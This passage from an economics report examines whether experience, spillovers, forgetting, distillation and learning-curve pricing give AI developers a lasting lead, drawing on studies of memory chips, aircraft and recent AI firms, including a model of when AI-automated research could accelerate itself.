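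xAI took a more expensive route. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and its Grok 4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out a month later. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used around five times less training computation. One interpretation is that OpenAI's greater experience saved it a factor of five, and that xAI made up for its lack of history with hardware. Epoch AI doubts that the gap reflects genuine progress in software, however, and two models are too few to separate experience from other differences between the companies.

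Hardware alone does not seem to be enough, either. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. This suggests that these rivals may be able to earn more from the chips than xAI can.

DeepSeek and xAI both contradict the claim that a developer needs years of deployment to build a competitive model. They are weaker evidence about how much experience matters, since both newcomers hired people who had learned elsewhere and started with public methods. There is also a selection effect, because the two companies are famous for catching up, and well-funded companies that failed to catch up rarely appear in such comparisons.

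Few newcomers with much less computation have overtaken the leaders. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation can narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computation but probably can't eliminate it. Chinese developers have stayed roughly the same distance behind the American frontier, which Epoch attributes to a fairly stable gap in computation. If followers could skip experiments by copying, they should spend a larger share of their computation on final training runs. MiniMax may fit that prediction, but Z.ai does not.

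### Skill in training models

Developers do accumulate some experience in-house. In an OpenAI video about making GPT-4.5, published in April 2025, Paino estimated that five to ten people could retrain a model at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI had needed a far larger team for the original two years earlier. That is a large drop in the number of people needed to make the same product, much like the fall in labour hours on the B-17.

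The remark doesn't show where the saving came from. Some of it probably came from tacit skill that engineers can't easily write down, such as recognizing early that a run is going wrong. Some came from software that OpenAI wrote along the way, and some from better chips and research published by others. A five-person team with OpenAI's code is also in a different position from five experienced people starting with nothing.

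Keeping thousands of chips busy is the part of training that most resembles factory work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that such engineering could make a first, careless implementation 20 times faster, and that threefold gains may remain months later. But a company that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity can improve at most 2.5-fold. New chips and larger clusters bring new problems, so the engineers must redo much of the work. From outside, the company seems to stay at 40% even though its staff keep learning. A newcomer would start behind on this skill, but only by a limited amount.

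### When the model does the research

So far, people have done the research. Once a developer uses its models for research, the pace of that research begins to depend on past computation, because the models are the product of earlier training and experiments, and each copy adds research labour. A leader's accumulated computation then improves the model it sells and speeds up its work on the next one.

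Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three responses exceeds one:

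r · e · 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research. If r is 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, which amounts to an experience curve for research with a learning rate of 50%. The 6.5 is the response of capability to efficiency, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. The proportion by which one more point raises effective research effort, e, is unknown.

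Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The threshold for e is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that e has actually been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. At 9%, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. They conclude that the loop has not reached that point but is getting stronger.

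That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Keeping their other values and changing only this one gives very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Forethought's 13-month doubling at fixed computation) | 0.6 | 26% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess, including data and later training stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

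The 9% estimate is well below the threshold in the first row and above it in the last. Whether automated research could keep accelerating without more chips therefore depends on whether progress comes from scale or from discovery. If past gains came mostly from larger runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips should expect much less from extra research, even if AI systems did much of it.

The estimate of e is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also show how to calculate e from spending, by multiplying the share of the research budget that goes to running AI models by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. For e to be 9%, that share would have to be between 30% and 60%, yet they assume elsewhere that the share is still low. Developers may be getting far more from these models than they pay for, or the reported speed-ups may overstate the gain in research.

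The speed-up figures come mainly from developers and their staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 times for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It also says that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

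These figures all point the same way, but none measures research progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a 100-fold rise may start from a very small base. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but the same models rarely solve complex debugging problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that current evaluations do not show how much an improvement in a model's research ability speeds up later development.

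Uneven ability could also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient would cut total computation by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient would cut it by only 50%. Progress would then stall until someone improved the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which models get better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, possibly because the data for other work is harder to collect. Real-world use could then matter more.

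A newcomer can automate research by renting a leader's model, which gives it some of the benefit of computation it didn't pay for. But a leader can keep its best model to itself for a while and can afford to run more copies. Epoch AI expects that these advantages could widen the capability gap even if the computation gap stays the same.

### How well each hypothesis holds up

Deployment has the least evidence behind it as a source of knowledge. Companies have come close to the frontier without much deployment, and OpenAI used more of its computation for experiments than for serving users. Deployment may help more financially, since revenue pays for chips and researchers. But investors have been willing to fund companies far beyond their sales, which limits this advantage.

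There is strong evidence that computation matters, but mostly the computation a developer can use now. Larger training runs get more out of known methods, and more computing power allows more experiments. A developer doesn't need a long history to benefit from either, and computing use grows so quickly that older computation is a small part of the total. The main exception is knowledge gained from past experiments, whose value depends on how long rivals take to acquire it.

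Strong evidence also supports the importance of research effort, particularly from DeepSeek and from the gains due to better data. Time alone explains little, since Gundlach's results suggest that algorithmic progress would have been far slower without the growth in computation. On present evidence, a newcomer with good researchers and as many chips as the leader could probably catch up in a few years without serving many users. This conclusion is least certain for the period now beginning, because a leader that uses its best models for research can turn a temporary advantage in computation into faster discovery.

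## Does experience stay with the developer that gained it?

An early lead in experience lasts only if rivals can't easily acquire the same knowledge and the leader doesn't lose it. Makers of memory chips learned about three times as much from producing a chip themselves as from a rival producing one, while one aircraft maker lost more than a third of its experience each year. AI developers probably keep less of what they learn to themselves than chipmakers did, because rivals can train on their models' answers as well as hire their staff, but a large lead in computation is harder to copy.

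### Spillovers and forgetting

Suppose a firm starts the year with effective experience E and makes q units during the year, while its rivals together make Q units. Its experience at the end of the year is

E_new = (1 − d) · E + q + s · Q

The spillover rate, s, is how much a firm learns from a rival's unit compared with one of its own. The forgetting rate, d, is the share of old experience the firm loses in a year. Wright's law for a single firm assumes both are zero.

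At a learning rate of 20%, a firm with four times its only rival's cumulative output has 36% lower costs if no experience spills over. If each firm gains 30% of the other's experience (s = 0.3), the leader's effective experience is 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3 and the rival's is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the cost advantage falls to 19%. Spillovers also cap the cost advantage. A newcomer that has produced nothing starts with 30% of the leader's experience, so the leader's costs can be at most 32% lower, however much the leader has produced.

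Forgetting wears the lead away over time. For two firms with the same s and d, the gap in experience changes each year as follows:

gap_new = (1 − d) · gap + (1 − s) · (leader's output − rival's output)

If the rival matches the leader's output from now on, the last term is zero and the gap shrinks by the fraction d every year. If the leader keeps producing more than the rival, the gap settles at (1 − s)/d times the yearly difference in output. In both cases, the benefit of having started first fades away. Without forgetting, the gap would never close, although it would matter less as both firms' totals grew.

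### How much chipmakers and shipyards learned from rivals

Early in the production of a new memory chip, as much as 90% of the output can be defective, but with experience this can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied how much of this learning stayed inside each firm, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms for seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share, assuming that a firm with a larger share had lower costs. They then estimated how much weight to give rivals' output in explaining the fall in costs.

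Chipmakers' costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of effective experience, which counts a firm's own output in full and its rivals' output at a fraction called the spillover rate. That rate averaged 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for rivals abroad, so national borders made little difference. Because the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, rivals' output usually added more to a firm's experience than its own did. For example, if a firm has made 20 of every 100 chips, the other 80 count as 24 at a spillover rate of 0.3.

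*Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001) found the same combination in American shipyards during the Second World War. Spillovers may have contributed more to productivity growth than the yards' own learning, yet the spillover rate between yards was small. A firm in this position keeps most of what it learns from producing an extra unit, but it would still learn a good deal from other firms if it produced less.

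The figure of 0.3 is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow's first method gave such wide margins of error that it hardly constrained s, and for one generation of chips the estimate was above 2. Their more precise estimates depend on a simplifying assumption, and if it is wrong, those estimates are too high. They also couldn't tell how the knowledge spread between firms. Engineers changing jobs or talking to each other could explain it, but firms in joint ventures did not seem to learn more from their partners than from other rivals.

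In some industries, firms gain little from each other's experience. Anderson, Leslie and Wolak studied American wind farms built between 2001 and 2015 in *Measuring the Impact of Own and Others' Experience on Project Costs*. They found that firms' costs fell with their own experience, but found no evidence that firms benefited from the experience of others.

### Forgetting at Lockheed

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first, but the hours then rose again. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* attributes the rise to lost experience. Airlines' orders were erratic and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, so the company repeatedly laid off workers and later had to train new ones. Its union contract made this worse because senior workers had first claim on better jobs, and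 filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. At that rate, a company with constant output never has more experience than it would gain from about 25 months of production. If a rival began to match the company's output, 23% of the original gap in experience would be left after three years.

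Allowing for forgetting cut the model's squared errors by more than three-quarters. Other explanations fit less well. A strike in late 1977 came too early to explain a second peak in labour hours in March 1980. Lost economies of scale don't explain that peak either, because output was high at the time.

Some producers may forget little or nothing, though. Earlier studies had reported rapid forgetting in wartime shipbuilding, but Thompson re-examined the original records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found a much lower rate, which "may well be zero". Benkard's estimate comes from a product that workers made slowly and largely by hand, in a company with high staff turnover. An organization that stores more of its knowledge in software should forget less.

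A firm can also lose experience by changing its product. In 1978 Lockheed introduced an L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70% of its experience with the older versions carried over, even though the same plants built both. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips did little to lower the cost of the next. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds that some knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed a process, so a company loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another factory.

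AI developers replace their products far more often. If a developer released two models a year and 70% of its experience carried over to each new one, 49% would remain after a year, even if no staff left or forgot anything. The actual figure is unknown and must differ between kinds of experience. Code for running large clusters probably carries over well, but data on what users want can go out of date within a month, as Meta found with its reward models.

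### Published methods, staff and proof that something works

When a developer publishes a method in full, the method's spillover rate is close to 1 for any rival with the chips and skill to use it. Even partial information can be enough for others to nearly reproduce a method. Google DeepMind shared few details when it introduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months.

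Rivals also benefit from learning that something is possible, which Epoch AI compares to the first four-minute mile. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of success, so a developer spends an average of $500 million per success. If a competitor's product shows that the idea works and raises the chance to 80%, the average drops to $125 million, even if the competitor reveals nothing about its method. This may be one reason several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

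Staff who leave take with them skills that papers leave out, such as knowing which ideas fail at large scale. A researcher who changes jobs can therefore add to a rival's experience while reducing the old employer's. But researchers also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Large developers also recruit heavily from universities, which have far less computing power.

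Epoch AI argues that copying can close a gap only if it helps followers much more than leaders, and doubts that it does. Leaders also read the academic literature and can study a follower's methods, especially if the follower releases its models. In the formula, however, the same spillover rate s helps a follower more because the follower has more to learn. In the two-firm example, an s of 0.3 raised the follower's effective experience by 120% and the leader's by 7.5%.

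Epoch AI's other objections are stronger. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. Copying the leader's knowledge also does not give a follower the leader's chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

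### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can get some of the benefit of the leader's computation through distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the leader's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

The answers that a leader's model gives reflect everything that shaped the model, including the leader's research, paid annotators and user feedback. A follower that trains on those answers can get some of the benefit of the leader's deployment experience without serving the leader's users.

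How much capability passes to the new model depends on its size and on the task. DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had trained on the answers of its own reasoning model, R1. Their starting points were the Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH, and on the science benchmark GPQA:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
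|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, reaching the same score would have taken several times as much pretraining computation for GPQA and more than a hundred times as much for MATH. These differences suggest that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much a follower gains overall.

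The broader evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's smaller models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, come close to the originals in casual use. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

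The data needed to distill another developer's model is cheap compared with the rest of development. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, those amounts would cost $80,000 and $2 million, which are both small compared with MiniMax's $141 million budget for research computation.

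A follower can learn only part of what it needs to build the next model by imitating a leader's model (distillation). Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and the follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, so it doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap in computation. If the reduction were fourfold, for example, the follower would still need 2.5 times the computation it has.

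### How long followers take to catch up

Open-weight models are a useful measure of spillovers because anyone can test them, and many of their developers have much less computation than the leaders. Epoch AI finds that these models' lag behind the best closed models has been roughly constant, even though the gap in training computation has grown. Copying and the developers' own research may both have helped them keep up.

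The lag also depends on which companies release their weights. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. By April 2026, Alibaba was showing signs of moving toward closed models, and Meta had wavered between open and closed releases. If a strong developer stops releasing weights, the measured lag can lengthen even if followers are learning as fast as before.

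The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has tried to measure catching up directly. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training computation needed for a given capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on a capability index, the study fitted a trend to the models that had reached that score with less computation than any earlier model. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gave about 60-fold a year.

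These rates are far above the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, partly because MIRI's figures include later stages of training and anything followers gained by distillation. Those figures measure how quickly followers can repeat an achievement, which may be much faster than leaders can produce new ones.

One critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which had used so much computation for their capability that later models would look efficient beside them. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. But the estimates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and tuning for benchmarks may have raised some later models' scores. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was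 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

A catch-up rate can be turned into a lag. If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year and the follower's own computation grows by a factor of g, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation needs

t = ln 10 / (ln r + ln g)

years to match what the leader can do today. In months, that gives:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Follower's computation stays constant | Follower's computation grows fivefold a year |
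|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 10 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 6 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 5 |

A tenfold lead in computation therefore puts a developer between five months and two years ahead. The lower figures probably understate how long a follower needs to catch up, because they count only the final training run and leave out the experiments needed to prepare it.

A follower can be only a short time behind the leader and still never catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford any given level of performance, and every developer, including the leader, gets more performance for the same money. They report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, but by then the leaders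 were training better models. Followers catch up completely only where performance reaches a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

### How leaders keep knowledge to themselves

Leading developers can reduce spillovers by publishing less. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished improvements in algorithms and hardware to widen the lead of the largest developers, which employ many skilled researchers. Keeping a model's weights private also prevents rivals from running or modifying it, but a developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. Secrecy is never complete, since staff leave and competitors may steal secrets.

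A developer can make distillation harder by offering its best model only to selected customers, or by using it only internally. If a leader uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and a follower needs six months after the release to match it, comparisons of public models would show a six-month lag. But the follower would match the model ten months after the leader first used it. During the first four months, the follower would have none of the model's answers to train on and might not know that the advance was possible. Rivals who can't see how far ahead the leader is may also reach different conclusions about whether it is safe to slow down.

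A leader that withholds a model loses sales and learns nothing from the customers who would have used it. If usage data matters as little as the evidence from search and coding tools suggests, the lost sales matter more, and a leader with other sources of money can afford to wait. A developer that needs revenue to pay for its next chips has more reason to release the model, even though rivals can then learn from it.

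## How does learning from experience change competition between firms?

Learning by doing gives a firm a reason to sell cheaply at first, because each sale lowers its later costs. If the learning is strong and rivals can't share in it, a small lead can grow until one firm dominates. AI developers have at times priced very low, but the early leader has lost market share. Developers also seem to learn too little from serving users to justify more than a small discount.

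### The cost that should guide output

*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models firms whose unit costs fall as their own accumulated output grows. A firm in this position will sell too little if it considers only its current cost, because each unit it produces also lowers the cost of later units.

Suppose a firm plans to make eight units. Its total cost is the sum of the first eight unit costs on its experience curve. If it makes one extra unit now, every later unit moves one place along the curve, so total cost rises only by the cost of the ninth unit. Without discounting, the firm should therefore base today's output on the cost of the last unit it will ever make.

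If a unit now costs 10, the learning rate is 20% and cumulative output will grow eightfold (three doublings), the guiding cost is 10 × 0.8³ = 5.12. A sale that brings in 7 is 3 below the current unit cost, but it adds only 5.12 to the firm's total cost because the experience makes later units cheaper, so the firm gains 1.88. The sale would be profitable even if the firm had no rivals, so selling below current cost does not prove that a firm is trying to drive rivals out.

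The rule also doesn't always lead to a price below current cost. It applies to marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more unit. This is less than the price when a firm has to cut its price to sell more. If a 1% price cut raises a monopolist's sales by 2%, its best price is twice the guiding cost, or 10.24. If the same cut raises sales by 4%, the best price is 6.83.

Future savings are worth less than present ones, so Clemson University's *901 Notes* show that marginal revenue should equal current marginal cost minus the discounted savings that today's output brings in each later period. If experience doubles every year in the example, an extra unit saves 2.00 in the first year, 1.60 in the second and 1.28 in the third. A discount rate of 10% a year raises the guiding cost from 5.12 to about 5.7, and a rate of 30% raises it to about 6.6.

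The guiding cost also depends on how much the firm expects to sell. A rival that has the same current cost but expects only to double its cumulative output has a guiding cost of 8. The more optimistic firm will sell more today, which helps make its forecast come true.

### What rivals add

Early learning can also change how rivals behave later. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983) analysed the incentive this creates in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance*. In a textbook case, two firms each choose how much to sell, and demand is linear. A firm that sells 30 units and cuts its unit cost by $1 gains about $30 directly, and roughly another $10 because its rival sells less when facing a stronger competitor. This extra gain gives the firm a reason to produce more at the start than it would if it considered only the guiding cost. The rival has the same incentive, so both may end up with lower profits.

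Fudenberg and Tirole also found that learning is incompatible with perfect competition if a firm can expand at a constant unit cost at any given moment. The firm that makes the most learns the most, so nothing keeps firms small. The result changes if rapid expansion is expensive. *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1997) studies firms that take the market price as given and are free to enter. Mature firms earn a return on what they have learned, but early losses offset it, so total profits are zero. The outcome is socially efficient, even though some experienced firms may have to leave. Early losses followed by high margins can therefore occur in a market that works well.

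Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988) argued that learning tends to concentrate an industry when firms keep it to themselves, because a firm with slightly lower costs sells more and so learns more. How far this goes depends on the strength of the learning. Suppose that two firms choose how much to sell, that the market price is 20 minus their combined sales, and that the leader has twice the follower's experience. For simplicity, each firm looks only at its current cost:

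| Learning rate | Leader's unit cost | Follower's unit cost | Leader's sales relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, early | 8 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 30%, early | 7 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 20%, after costs have halved | 4 | 5 | 1.21 |
| 30%, after costs have halved | 3.5 | 5 | 1.33 |

The leader's proportional lead in experience grows only if it sells more than twice as much as the follower. That happens in just one of the four cases, when learning is strong and the product is still expensive. Once both firms' costs are low compared with what buyers will pay, the cost difference matters less and the follower begins to catch up.

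Cabral and Riordan (1994) modeled firms that look ahead and compete on price for one buyer at a time. They showed that if firms care either very little or a great deal about the future, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and this probability rises with its lead. Firms that care little compare current costs, and the leader's are lower. Firms that care a great deal know that if the follower catches up, fierce competition will reduce profits for both, so the leader has more to lose from missing a sale. When firms care a moderate amount, the follower may want the sale more, because it would lower the follower's costs more than the leader's.

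### Building an advantage and denying one

Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, separated two motives for a low price. In their model, two firms compete for each buyer, and may also enter or leave the market. A firm that wins a sale moves down its own experience curve, which they call the advantage-building motive. It also stops its rival from moving down, which is the advantage-denying motive. The best price satisfies

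marginal revenue = c − B − Y · D

In this formula, c is the firm's current unit cost, B is the value to the firm of the extra experience, D is the loss the firm would suffer if its rival gained the experience instead, and Y is the probability that the rival would make the sale if the firm did not. With c = 10, B = 3, D = 2 and Y = 0.5, the firm should sell until marginal revenue falls to 10 − 3 − (0.5 × 2) = 6.

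The formula shows why regulators find it hard to define predatory pricing, or pricing low to eliminate a competitor. A test based on short-run profit would count the whole sacrifice of 4 as predatory, although 3 of the 4 would make the firm more efficient. A second definition counts only the denying motive. The narrowest definition counts only the parts of B and D that come from making the rival more likely to quit.

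Firms' expectations can matter as much as their costs. In their baseline case, Besanko and colleagues found three equilibria with the same costs and demand. In the most aggressive, two new firms each set an opening price of −34.78, meaning they would pay the buyer to take the product. Firms price this aggressively because they expect it to work, and that expectation is self-fulfilling. When the economists made firms ignore predatory motives, broadly defined, such equilibria disappeared. Later buyers then paid less and had more choice, but early buyers lost the very low prices.

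An earlier model by Besanko and others (2010) showed that forgetting can make pricing more aggressive, because a firm that loses experience needs sales to keep what it has. Depending on the rates of learning and forgetting, the industry could settle anywhere from one firm holding a moderate lead to one firm dominating completely.

Spillovers weaken both motives. Suppose one of two firms will make the next sale, and the other will learn a fraction s as much from it. A firm that wins the sale gains 1 unit of experience instead of s, and its rival gains s instead of 1. Winning therefore increases the firm's own experience by 1 − s and reduces its rival's by the same amount, compared with losing. At the spillover rate of about 0.3 measured for memory chips, both effects are 30% smaller than they would be without spillovers. If s = 1, winning gives neither firm an advantage in experience.

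The motive to deny experience to a rival also requires that the firms compete for the same sale. When a lower price brings in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, Y is close to zero and the rival loses no experience. In a fast-growing market such as AI, some of the extra demand probably comes from such customers.

### A flywheel with two outcomes

AI companies often describe a "data flywheel", in which a better model attracts more users, whose data make the next model better. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, built a market model around this idea. A developer's stock of useful data changes at the rate

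η · tokens served − μ · stock of data

where η is how much useful data the developer gets from each token and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value. Data and computation together produce capability, and each makes the other more useful. Customers prefer more capable models, but their tastes differ, so the best model does not win everyone. With the chosen values, a model that is 10% more capable than three equal rivals, at the same price, gets about 30% of the market instead of 25%.

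Zhang and Zhang simulated four developers over 20 years and gave one of them 10% more data at the start. When η/μ was below about 1.5, that advantage faded and the four kept similar market shares. Above 1.5, the advantage grew until one developer had nearly the whole market. Their baseline value of 1.2 falls in the range where shares stay similar, but they assumed this value rather than measuring it. The ratio also depends on the units in which they count data, so nobody can take it directly from a company's records.

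The mathematical support for the threshold is weak. Zhang and Zhang derive a condition for one winner and report that it closely matches the simulation. But their condition multiplies η/μ by the ratio of tokens served to data, and in the long run that product is always 1, so the result does not depend on η/μ. With their baseline values it is 1.58, well above the 0.6 at which they say the market becomes unstable, so the condition predicts a single winner in the case that was stable in the simulation. The condition also treats the faster depreciation of lagging models as a stabilizing force, although in their simulations it helps drive laggards out. The idea that a fast enough flywheel could tip the market remains plausible, but the figure of 1.5 comes from one simulation.

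In the same model, research has a larger effect than user data. A developer that raised its research intensity by 50% captured nearly the entire market within five years, even with η/μ at its "stable" value. When a leading developer stopped research, its share fell from 25% to almost nothing within three years. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. An AI model loses commercial value when a rival releases a better one, even if its own performance hasn't changed.

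The model leaves out Spence's incentive because each developer sets its price to maximize current profit, ignoring the data that extra sales would bring. Its price is therefore always above the cost of serving one more token, and the premium rises steeply as its chips fill up. The premium is twice its minimum when half the capacity is in use and ten times its minimum at 90%. The model can help explain high prices when chips are scarce, but not why a developer would sell at a loss.

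### Openness as a competitive choice

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the developer has a reason to charge less now in order to earn more later. The paper's economic model includes a developer, a rival that arrives in the second period, and a deployer, a customer that builds an application on a developer's AI model. As people use the application, the deployer gets better at adapting the developer's model to its purposes, but the underlying model does not improve.

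The developer chooses its fee and how much to disclose about its model. Disclosure makes the model easier to adapt, which increases use, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. In the second period, the deployer stays with the original developer if

k · use in the first period ≥ openness

where k is how much each unit of use lowers the cost of adapting the same model later. The developer's best choice is always one of these:

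- Harvest: a high fee and full openness, which earns as much as possible before the deployer leaves.
- Defend: a high fee and limited openness, which keeps the deployer.
- Dominate: a low fee and somewhat more openness, which builds up enough experience to keep the deployer.

With the values Xu and colleagues use in one illustration, the developer's total profit over both periods is:

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
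|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | **7.81** | 7.31 | 5.94 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** |

A low price is profitable only when learning is strong. When learning is weaker, at k = 0.20, the developer does better by restricting openness and keeping its fee at 2.5 per unit of use than by cutting the fee to 0.5. If the deployer can take its experience to the rival's model, the developer will find it harder to keep the deployer as a customer and has less reason to charge the low fee. Spillovers between producers reduce the incentive to price low in a similar way.

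Developers have made different choices about openness. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but not those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed but released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. These choices could reflect moves between the three strategies, but Xu and colleagues caution that differences in capability, related products and marketing can produce similar patterns. Some deployers also avoid depending on one supplier. Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers, which suggests that at least part of its experience carries over between them.

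### Prices, spending and leadership in 2025 and 2026

If private learning drove prices, developers should start below cost and hold their prices roughly steady while costs fall toward them. If learning spread quickly to rivals, prices and costs should fall together. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell slowly, and Tunguz reported that vendors were moving from subsidies to profitable prices in 2026. Both seem to fit the first pattern better. But without data on costs, a flat list price could just as well reflect a margin that was positive from the start and grew as costs fell.

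Some price changes, such as DeepSeek's higher rates at peak hours, are better explained by a shortage of computing capacity than by learning from experience. Higher prices discourage use, which a company would want if its chips were already busy, but not if it were trying to gain experience from every extra token. When capacity is the limit, a lower price brings little additional experience because the developer cannot serve many more tokens without taking chips away from research, and developers seem to learn more from research.

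Losses are also poor evidence of learning-curve pricing. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from users and spends $6 billion serving them and $8 billion on research and training. It loses $4 billion, even though its revenue more than covers the cost of serving users. Such a case is realistic, since OpenAI used more computation for experiments than for serving users in 2024.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing and infrastructure rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. This is consistent with the Red Queen effect, in which a developer must keep investing to hold its position, but also with the simpler explanation that Anthropic expected demand to grow and bought the chips to meet it. Neither explanation requires Anthropic to learn much from serving users.

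Changes in market position are the clearest evidence against a strong flywheel. OpenAI had the most users early on, but by Du's figures its market share roughly halved over three years, and DeepSeek and xAI came close to the frontier without much deployment. If user data had tipped the market toward a single winner, OpenAI's share should have grown.

These newcomers may have succeeded because of unusually good research or spending that few others can match, which would hide a weaker feedback loop. The loop could become stronger if developers found ways to learn more from each interaction, especially from long tasks in which an agent's success or failure is clear. A market can also settle on three or four firms instead of returning to open competition.

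### Other reasons for low prices

Spence's rule can be used to check how large a discount learning can justify, counting only the savings caused by the firm's own sales. The learning rates fitted to AI prices also reflect other causes, so using them would greatly exaggerate the incentive to discount. At a rate of 40%, for example, an eightfold rise in output would cut the guiding cost from 10 to 2.16.

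The prices of models already on sale imply a learning rate of only about 2%. At that rate the guiding cost is 10 × 0.98³ = 9.41, so a firm can justify pricing about 6% below current cost. The true learning rate may be higher, since list prices may not fully reflect what a company has learned. But anyone who explains deep discounts by learning has to show that the gains missing from list prices are large.

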